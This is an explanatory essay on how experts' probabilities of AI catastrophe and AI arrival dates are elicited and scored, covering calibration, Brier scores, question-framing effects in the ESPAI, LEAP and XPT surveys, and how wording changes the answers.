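# Eliciting AI risk probabilities from experts: equivalent bets, calibration training and decomposition

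## What would it mean for an expert's probability of AI catastrophe to be well calibrated?

Expert elicitation means asking specialists to put numbers on their uncertainty, usually when there is too little data to estimate those numbers directly. Decision analysts use it to estimate how long a system will run before it fails, or what a project will cost. Over the past decade, AI researchers have been asked when machines will outperform human workers and how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Insiders call the probability of catastrophe "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom".

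The shorthand reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. His own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. Insiders had given similar figures before. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, had estimated 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

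Critics objected more to the stated probabilities than to the concern about AI. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepted that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them. He objected that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, which nobody has for an unprecedented event, whereas epidemiologists arguing about COVID at least had earlier outbreaks to study. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She also restated the "next decade" in Hubinger's 10% forecast as "by 2030", which cuts about six years off his deadline and makes the forecast much more alarming.

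Forecasts that leave out the number are also hard to check. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, backed the warning but spoke only of "meaningful risk", which is too vague to be proved wrong (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing expert predictions, found many experts so vague that nobody held them to account. Tetlock's solution was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that waiting is an unsatisfactory test when the forecast is the death of everyone. Hinton seems to feel this difficulty too. He called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

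### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, took the view that such a number expresses a purely internal state and that there is no correct value in the world to compare it with. Researchers can, however, check a person's record over many statements. If someone gives 0.7 to a single statement and it turns out false, that does not show that the person made a mistake, but if they give 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent statements and only 25 turn out true, they are badly calibrated.

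That problem is poor calibration. A person is well calibrated if, over the long run, the things to which they give 10% happen about 10% of the time, the things to which they give 80% happen about 80% of the time, and so on up the scale. Suppose a forecaster answers ten yes-or-no questions:

| Forecast | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared gap | Hit rate at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | no | 0.04 | 1 in 5 (20%) |
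| 2 | 20% | no | 0.04 | |
| 3 | 20% | yes | 0.64 | |
| 4 | 20% | no | 0.04 | |
| 5 | 20% | no | 0.04 | |
| 6 | 80% | yes | 0.04 | 4 in 5 (80%) |
| 7 | 80% | yes | 0.04 | |
| 8 | 80% | no | 0.64 | |
| 9 | 80% | yes | 0.04 | |
| 10 | 80% | yes | 0.04 | |
| Average | | | **0.16** (Brier score) | |

The squared gap is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For forecast 3, it is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps, and lower is better. A forecaster would score zero only by being completely certain and correct every time.

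This forecaster is perfectly calibrated on the ten questions, because the events given each probability happened at that rate. A colleague who says 50% every time is also perfectly calibrated, because five of the ten events happened. The colleague's Brier score is worse, at 0.25, because the forecasts lack discrimination. A forecaster with discrimination gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Another colleague might say 5% wherever the first forecaster said 20%, and 95% wherever the first forecaster said 80%. This second colleague separates likely from unlikely events as well as the first forecaster does, but is overconfident and scores about 0.18.

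The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into exactly these parts, and Lichtenstein and colleagues set out his result. With b for the share of all the events that happened:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + miscalibration − discrimination

Miscalibration is the average squared difference between each stated level and its hit rate. Discrimination, which Murphy called "resolution", is the average squared difference between each level's hit rate and b. Here b is 0.5, so the first term is 0.25 for all three people. The forecaster in the table scores 0.25 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.16, the colleague who always says 50% scores 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25, and the bold one scores 0.25 + 0.0225 − 0.09 = 0.1825. An expert can therefore score well despite poor calibration, and a perfectly calibrated expert's forecasts can be useless because they don't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones.

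In practice, ten questions are far too few to judge calibration. A perfectly calibrated person who says 20% five times will see exactly one of the five events happen only about 41% of the time, so a real record that short would usually look miscalibrated at some probability level. Rarer events require even more questions, and a person who says 1% needs hundreds before the hit rate means much. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the longer records then available and found that weather forecasters, who had stated probabilities for years as part of their job, were quite well calibrated, while most other people were overconfident.

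### Ranges and dates

When a question asks for a quantity instead of a yes or no, an expert can give a 90% range, meaning a low and a high value that the expert is 90% confident the truth lies between. About nine of every ten such ranges should contain the truth. If only six do, the ranges are too narrow, which researchers call overprecision. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overprecision in almost all the studies they reviewed. Ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time. Weather forecasters again seemed to be an exception, though the reviewers could not tell whether this was due to training, experience, the instructions or the ease of predicting tomorrow's temperature.

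The year in which AI gains a given capability is a quantity of this sort. Questions about it can fix either the year or the probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which put both kinds of question to 2,778 published AI researchers. Half of them got fixed-year questions, which asked how likely machines were to have reached a milestone within 10, 20 or 50 years. The other half got fixed-probability questions, which asked in how many years the milestone would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely.

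In principle, asking how likely a milestone is by a given year is equivalent to asking for the year by which it reaches a given probability. A person who thinks a milestone 50% likely by 2040 should name 2040 when asked for the year by which it is 50% likely. Three answers of either kind give three points on one rising curve, and Grace and colleagues fitted such a curve to each respondent's answers. The years a person names for 10% and 90% also bound an 80% range, so researchers can in principle check date forecasts for overprecision, but only once the milestone arrives or the later year has passed.

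Questions about catastrophe usually take the fixed-year form. The deadline matters because a question without one can never resolve to "no", however long humanity survives. ESPAI included one version of its question with no deadline and another with a limit of 100 years.

### Catastrophe, extinction and disempowerment

Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Survey researchers have also chosen different definitions.

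The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who were selected for very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population, more than 800 million people, within five years. The institute used the same threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters debated global risks. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the tournament asked about extinction separately. It counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction.

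Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment need not involve any deaths, so someone who expects people to survive but lose control of their future to machines can consistently give a high probability here and a low one to a question about extinction alone. The wording also makes scoring harder, since no one can verify by a deadline that a loss of power is permanent.

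At the low end, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's threshold for deaths is about 800 times higher. The same expert could therefore give a 10% chance of catastrophe in the MIT survey and a 1% chance in LEAP without changing their mind.

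### Scoring an event that happens once or never

Even when the question is well defined, the main difficulty is that calibration is measured over many forecasts, and AI catastrophe would be a single event. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a superforecaster who puts 17% on a ceasefire. That number is useful because the same person has given 17% to hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of them happened. Nobody has a comparable record of extinction forecasts. If Hubinger's event occurs, no one will be left to score the forecast, and if it does not, a 10% forecast has not been shown wrong, because it already allowed a 90% chance of survival.

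Humanity's survival would not be strong evidence against an expert who forecast a high risk. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that humanity won't survive the next decade, another gives 0.1%, and an observer trusts both forecasts equally. If humanity survives the decade, the observer should then put about 47% of their trust in the 10% forecast and 53% in the other.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that a good record on ordinary questions can identify the experts to trust on extinction. They give three reasons: extinction resembles nothing that anyone has forecast before, it is presumably rare, and long-range forecasts take too long to check. To illustrate the problem with rare events, they compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability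 below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if the events' probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the other forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score.

The figure of a trillion questions is so high partly because the two people forecast different events, so luck outweighs the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel, and by a rough calculation the number would be nearer 80,000. No expert will answer 80,000 questions either, so ordinary scoring can hardly detect exaggeration of very small risks, though it can identify someone who is careless around 30% or 70%.

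An expert's probability still shows how worried a well-informed person is, in a form that others can compare and challenge. The Cosmos Institute essay therefore seems to go too far when it comes close to calling such numbers meaningless, on the grounds that a claim that cannot be wrong about the world tells us nothing about it. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes a more measured criticism in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He accepts that subjective judgment may be the best evidence available, but objects to reducing it to one figure. He imagines a die with three hidden faces and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. One-third is a reasonable probability of rolling a star, but the evidence shows only that between one and four of the six faces have stars. With AI risk, most of the faces are hidden. Two experts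 can both say 25%, one because there is plenty of evidence for and against and the other because there is almost none, and a calibration score would not distinguish them.

Researchers can test the method an expert uses to arrive at a probability. They can try it on questions that have answers, such as general-knowledge questions or events due within months, and measure whether calibration improves. They must then assume that the improvement carries over to a question that differs in subject, time span and probably rarity. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this kind of generalization, arguing that a good record on elections would not make anyone believe the same forecaster's prediction of an alien landing. Their example concerns knowledge of the subject, though, and some errors in stated probabilities come from converting a belief into a number. If an expert is habitually overconfident in that step,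 both the habit and any correction to it could plausibly carry over from one topic to another.

This kind of test can be applied to three remedies. In an equivalent bet, an interviewer has the expert choose between a prize if the event happens and the same prize at a known chance, and adjusts that chance until the expert has no preference. Calibration training gives people many questions with known answers and shows them how far their confidence was from the share they got right. Decomposition replaces the single question with questions about the steps that lead to the event, such as whether anyone builds a sufficiently powerful system and whether people lose control of it, and combines the expert's answers into one probability.

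## How much do experts' AI timelines depend on how the question is asked?

In the 2023 ESPAI, the organizers randomly assigned researchers to two groups and asked both when machines would outperform people at every task. The only difference was whether the researchers had to fill in a date or a probability. One group's answers implied a 50% chance of this happening within about 17 years, and the other's within about 34.

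### Who answered the survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run ESPAI four times: in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before in one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The invitation was vague about the topic so that it wouldn't especially attract people with strong views on AI risk. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes a pilot in which the team offered about a thousand researchers $50 and another thousand nothing. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team then offered everyone the money.

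The respondents knew how AI systems work, but few had practice in forecasting. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues therefore treat the answers as educated guesses.

The survey software gave each person a random subset of the questions, which kept the survey short and let the team try several wordings of some questions, including the one about human extinction. Each person got either fixed-year or fixed-probability questions throughout. The team analyzed 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor.

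### Naming a year or naming a probability

Grace and colleagues define HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told people to consider whether this was feasible, whatever the pace of adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. These are the medians for HLMI:

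| | Fixed-year question | Fixed-probability question |
|---|---|---|
| What people had to answer | How likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? | In how many years will HLMI be 10%, 50% and 90% likely? |
| Median answers | 10%, 30% and 50% | 5, 20 and 50 years |

Experts gave later timelines when asked for a probability than when asked for a year. Those who had to name a year put the 50% point 20 years out. Those who had to give a probability for 20 years out gave only 30%, and they did not reach 50% until 40 years out. The time to a 10% chance also doubled, from 5 years when experts named a year to 10 when they gave a probability.

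To get the headline dates, Grace and colleagues then average all the respondents' fitted curves year by year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. This gives 2040 for the fixed-probability group and 2057 for the fixed-year group. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight.

The format also matters for much more ordinary milestones. Adamczewski's example is a machine that can do a retail salesperson's job better and more cheaply than a person. The median respondent to the fixed-year question thought this 50% likely by 2043, while about 85% of those asked the fixed-probability question gave 2043 or earlier as their 50% year. The fixed-year form has produced later dates in every published round of the survey.

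In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found that framing affected the answers to every prediction question they put to 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016, as it had in their pilot studies. Psychologists had already documented the effect but offered "no clear guidance on which framing leads to more accurate predictions", so the team averaged the results from the two framings. In their report on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues still did not know which framing was more accurate, and averaged again. Averaging is a sensible default, but it only helps if the two framings err in opposite directions. If one of them is about right, the average is worse than that framing alone.

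The combined HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047, which is less than the 17-year gap between the two question formats in a single survey. The change over time is still informative, because the organizers asked nearly identical questions in both rounds, and the fixed-probability answers on their own also moved significantly. An ESPAI date is harder to compare with a date from another survey, which may have asked the question differently.

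Researchers also disagree widely when they answer the same question. When asked for the year in which HLMI becomes 50% likely, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 7 to 50 years away. Background explains some of this. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI within 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it within 74. In 2023, the Asian group still expected it about 11 years sooner than everyone else. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, this group was only 84% as likely to take part as the average researcher on the list, so a full turnout would probably have made the 2023 date slightly earlier.

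### Every task or every occupation

Changing the milestone shifted the dates even more than changing the question format did. Some ESPAI respondents forecast HLMI and others forecast full automation of labor, defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

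These forecasts seem to be in the wrong order. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complex task. Once machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same anomaly, with gaps of more than 60 years. But no individual contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both questions. Many might have revised one of their answers if they had seen both questions.

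The 2116 date is itself shaky. The fixed-year version asked about dates no later than 2073, 50 years away. Respondents on average gave full automation about a 25% chance by then, so their 50% date comes from extrapolating the fitted curve beyond their answers. In the fixed-probability version, the median respondent gave a date 70 years away, 2093. Some people answered "never", which the team entered as 100 million years. Adamczewski also found that, for full automation by 2080 and by 2100, one large cluster of respondents is near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of the two describes hardly anyone. Under the original method, full automation does not become 80% likely until 2843.

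Even so, the gap is large in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. The median respondent asked about fixed years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and full automation a 10% chance within 50 years.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ, but they list several possible reasons, and the survey's own data are relevant to most of them. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume no major disruption to science, so respondents to the full automation question may have been allowing for wars or collapses. Full automation reaches only 20% in 2051 by the original method, while HLMI reaches 50% in 2047. If the two milestones are really the same event, and a major disruption would rule it out completely, the chance of such a disruption before 2047 would have to be at least 60% to bring 50% down to 20%. If a disruption would only delay the event, the chance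 would have to be higher still. Few AI researchers can have thought disruption that likely over the next 24 years, so this is at most a small part of the explanation.

Another suggestion is that "occupation" makes people think of physical work and "task" does not. The evidence is mostly against this. In 2023 the organizers asked people which existing occupation would be among the last to become automatable. The most popular category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Health practitioners, some of whom work with their hands, came third with 56. AI research, which is desk work, is an even clearer example from the 2016 survey. Respondents with North American first degrees expected machines to be able to do an AI researcher's job in about 124 years, but every task in 74. Those with Asian first degrees expected 109 years for the job and 30 for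 every task. They even expected all occupations to be automated slightly sooner than AI research, in 104 years.

Respondents may also have been thinking about adoption, although they were told to consider only feasibility. Automating a task is a matter of what a machine can do, but automating an occupation suggests that people lose their jobs, which depends on employers, laws and customers. Grace and colleagues suggest this explanation based on testing the questions on volunteers, and I know of nothing in the data that rules it out.

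The order of the questions may matter too. Respondents who got the full-automation question had first estimated when four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automatable, and then named a job they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just said that mathematicians won't be automatable for 80 years can hardly say that all occupations will be in 30. Respondents to the HLMI question had no such prompt, and may have pictured typical tasks when they read "every task". This seems the most plausible of the explanations, but it can't be the whole one, because respondents already gave a very late date for AI research as a single job. Researchers could easily run a direct test by giving the warm-up questions to a random half of each group and the instruction about disruption to another random half. ESPAI's published rounds changed all of these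 things at once.

The organizers also estimated the date indirectly, by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Someone who has worked in an area for five years and thinks it has covered a fifth of the distance implies that 20 years remain at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the HLMI forecast of 24 years and far from the 93 years for full automation. But each projection covers only one area, and machines cannot do every task until the slowest area reaches human level, so 19 years is better read as a lower limit than as support for the 2047 forecast.

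Adamczewski proposes treating the two milestones as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers. Weighting them equally and using the median instead of the average, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His reason is partly practical. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either milestone; six gave only HLMI's and one gave both. Pooling would stop people from choosing the date that suits them, but it also produces a date that neither group of respondents supported. If the warm-up questions explain the gap, it would be better to decide whether thinking about hard cases improves a forecast, and choose between the two sets of answers on that basis. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable".

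### Which format does better when the answer is known

None of this shows which dates are closer to the truth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that experts have no track record on this kind of prediction. But psychologists have compared the same question formats on quantities they could look up.

In *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions on Continuous Variables*, Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1978) tested five procedures for asking students almanac questions, such as the population of a country. In two procedures, students supplied values for stated levels of confidence, as in ESPAI's fixed-probability question. Decision analysts call these values fractiles. In the other three, the experimenters supplied the values and students said how likely the true figure was to be above or below each one, as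 in a fixed-year question. The experimenters then worked out a 98% range and a 50% range from each set of answers.

| Procedure | Truth outside the 98% range (ideal: 2%) | Truth inside the 50% range (ideal: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Values for stated probabilities | 34% | 42% |
| Values for stated odds | 24% | 42% |
| Probabilities for stated values | 5% | 57% |
| Odds for stated values | 5% | 47% |
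| Odds on a logarithmic scale for stated values | 20% | 31% |

The fractile question that most surveys use did worst on the wide range, with 17 times as many misses as a well-calibrated range would have. Giving people the values and asking for plain probabilities or odds nearly removed the problem. The poor result for the logarithmic scale suggests that how people record their answers also matters.

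The experiment was small, with seven to nine students per procedure and 20 quantities each. The fixed-value procedures also had an advantage unrelated to how people think, because an experimenter who asks whether a population is above 10, 20 or 30 million reveals roughly where the answer lies. ESPAI's organizers did not know the answer, so they could not reveal it this way, but respondents may still have taken the choice of 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint about which dates were reasonable.

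*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) had people choose between a bet on the quantity and a bet on a probability wheel, a spinner with a colored share of known size. One condition fixed the wheel and varied the value of the quantity, while the other fixed the value and varied the wheel. Fixing the value gave more accurate and more precise answers, and the answers rose more consistently, as they should. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. The advantage was consistent but small, which suggests that much of the very large difference in the 1978 experiment came from something other than the choice of what to hold fixed.

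*The Naïve Intuitive Statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) offers one explanation for why fixed values help. It proposes that people judge an unknown quantity by recalling a few similar cases and treating this small sample as if it represented all cases. Suppose someone estimating a country's population thinks of five comparable countries. The share of the five with more than 20 million people is, on average, a fair estimate of the share of all such countries. But the range from the smallest of the five to the largest will contain a sixth country only two-thirds of the time, even though it covers every case the person recalled. The same memories therefore produce reasonable probabilities but ranges that are too narrow.

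The account fits almanac questions better than it fits HLMI, for which there are no comparable cases to recall. It also predicts a different pattern from the one in ESPAI. If narrow ranges were the cause, the fixed-probability answers would bunch together, with the 10% year too late and the 90% year too early. Instead, the 10% and 50% years are both half as far away as in the fixed-year answers, so the whole curve has moved closer. The laboratory results are therefore a reason to distrust the width of the ranges that people give when they name years, but they offer only weak support for choosing the fixed-year estimate of 2057 over the fixed-probability estimate of 2040.

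Surveys that need ranges can get better ones by asking for each end separately. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, compared several formats on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. When people gave a single range that they were 80% sure of, the truth fell outside it far too often. Their ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be to be well calibrated. People did better when they first gave a figure that they were 90% sure was too low and then one that they were 90% sure was too high. Adding a middle estimate helped further. Each question seems to make people look for evidence in a different direction. ESPAI's fixed-probability form already asks for separate answers at 10%, 50% and 90%, so its organizers have little more to gain from this method.

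A more ambitious format asks for the whole probability distribution. In *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided all the possible values of a quantity into intervals and had people give a probability to each one. In three experiments, 90% ranges calculated from these probabilities contained the truth considerably more often than ranges people stated directly, whether the intervals were wider or narrower. People who had done the exercise also gave better ranges afterwards in the ordinary format, which is the aim of training people to widen their ranges. For AI timelines, the format would also let experts give a probability to "never".

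Hu and Simmons (2023) challenged this finding in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* They argued that confounds in the earlier work made it impossible to tell whether filling in a distribution had changed anyone's confidence. In ten studies without those confounds, people predicted the results of sports games or other participants' preferences, then expressed their confidence through ratings, probabilities or bets with real money. Filling in a distribution usually made people more overconfident. Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite, and suggest that the exercise reinforces what people already believe.

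The two results are partly compatible, because Haran and colleagues measured whether a range was wide enough, while Hu and Simmons measured how strongly people trusted their favorite prediction. A researcher who spreads probability over every decade of the century might well give a wider range and also become more confident in the decade they rate most likely. The format is probably still worth using in a survey that publishes ranges, but there is less reason to think it would make a headline date more accurate.

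### Dates from 2026

ESPAI's newest published timelines appear to be from the 2023 round. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in autumn 2025 it was still describing the results as coming soon.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports more recent estimates from the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happened. The median expert gave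 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

The experts gave even odds of AGI by 2050 only on the condition that it arrives this century, which they considered 80% likely. Reports can easily omit this condition, but including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%) and so corresponds to about 2057. This calculation is rough because it treats the medians of several answers as if one person had given them all. Still, the same responses can support a headline date of 2050 if the condition is dropped, or about 2057 if it is included.

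The definition of AGI adds further uncertainty, because a footnote in the institute's post describes AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panelists were also forecasting their fellow panelists' opinion, which could lag behind the event. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum disputes another LEAP question for a related reason in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

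LEAP's experts gave a date of 2050 for AGI, three years later than ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI. Yet LEAP's AGI should be easier to reach, since it leaves out physical work and allows machines to cost more than people, and its experts answered two and a half years after ESPAI's, following rapid progress. The two surveys differ in who answered, in the milestone and in the form of the question, and we can't tell from the published figures how much each difference contributes.

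Two other questions in the same LEAP wave can be compared more cleanly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model can complete. At the start of the survey, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The institute asked experts what this figure would be at the end of 2026 and when it would reach 8 hours. The median answers were 3.4 hours and 2030.

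Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the figure would pass 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, so the experts' two answers agree only if they expected progress to slow sharply after December. The public's answers are even further apart. Its median forecast of 3 hours by the end of 2026 implies a pace that reaches 8 hours around the end of 2027, but its median date for 8 hours was 2037. Superforecasters came closest to consistency, with forecasts of 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028. In this survey, asking for a year produced the later forecast, the reverse of the ESPAI pattern, so asking for dates does not always make people expect things sooner. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already more than the public's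 median forecast for the end of the year.

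## How much do probabilities of catastrophe depend on the wording and on who answers?

ESPAI's organizers also tried several wordings of their question about human extinction. The answers varied much less than the dates had, with a median of 5% or 10% for every wording. Researchers have found far larger differences by changing the units in which people answer and by asking different groups similar questions.

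### ESPAI's questions about extinction

In 2023 almost every respondent answered two questions about how badly AI might turn out. For one, they supposed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, the software gave each person one of three direct questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues report these results:

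| Outcome | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, supposing that HLMI exists | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

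When respondents divided 100% among possible outcomes, 38% of them gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. On the direct questions, 41% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version. The survey's summary range of 38% to 51% covers both kinds of question, so only part of that range comes from rewording the same question.

Some of these differences are illogical. Extinction through losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause human extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer to the question about losing control was twice as high as the median answer to the general question. The means differ by 3.2 points, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a mechanism probably makes the disaster easier to picture. Amos Tversky and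 Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a broader event that includes it. Some respondents may also have taken the loss of control as given and estimated only the chance that extinction would follow.

The "extremely bad" outcome received a mean probability of only 9%, while nearly the same people averaged about 17% on the direct questions. The outcome includes extinction along with anything comparably terrible, and respondents were asked to assume that HLMI exists. It should therefore have drawn at least as high a probability as the direct questions, unless people expected weaker AI to destroy humanity first. The format probably explains the gap, because someone who divides 100% among five outcomes has to take each point for extinction away from a good or neutral future listed beside it, whereas the direct question mentions only the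 disaster.

Adding the 100-year deadline lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Either researchers expect any such disaster to happen within a century, or few of them thought much about the deadline.

The choice of question even affects whether AI researchers appear to have become less worried between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability given to the extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the two direct questions asked in both years barely changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2% on the general question and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the one about control.

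### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

The answers to the general question were very lopsided, with a median of 5% and a mean three times as high. Suppose ten people answered 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. Their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, almost exactly the survey's figures, and the two highest answers would account for nearly three-quarters of the mean. The real answers had a similar shape. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the data and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about one researcher in twenty gave 70% or more.

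The median of the 1,321 answers is 5% and the mean is 16%. The median is the view of a researcher in the middle of the field. The mean is the probability for someone who gives every answer equal weight, including the 70% and the 0%. Both are legitimate, and which one to quote depends on what the reader wants to know, but "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" and "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" sound like conflicting findings.

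Neither the median nor the mean shows how low the lowest answers really are. If the two people at 0% in the example had meant one in a million, the printed median and mean would be the same. If the person at 1% had meant one in 10,000, the mean would fall only from 16.3% to 16.2%. A percentage scale is poorly suited to distinguishing a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million, though the two call for very different policies.

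### The tournament's experts and superforecasters

Participants in the XPT gave some probabilities below 1%. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They forecast privately, then debated their forecasts in teams, and could win cash prizes for explanations their teammates found useful. The questions about extinction and catastrophe had deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100.

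In their final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Only 29 AI experts answered.

The gap between experts and superforecasters depends on the question. They differed eightfold on the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, but about 200-fold on the same outcome by 2030, to which the median expert gave 0.02% and the median superforecaster 0.0001% (one in a million). They were fairly close on catastrophe from any cause by 2100, to which the median domain expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%.

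Forecasts varied far more within each group than the medians did between groups. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Months of debate changed few minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the first questions to resolve.

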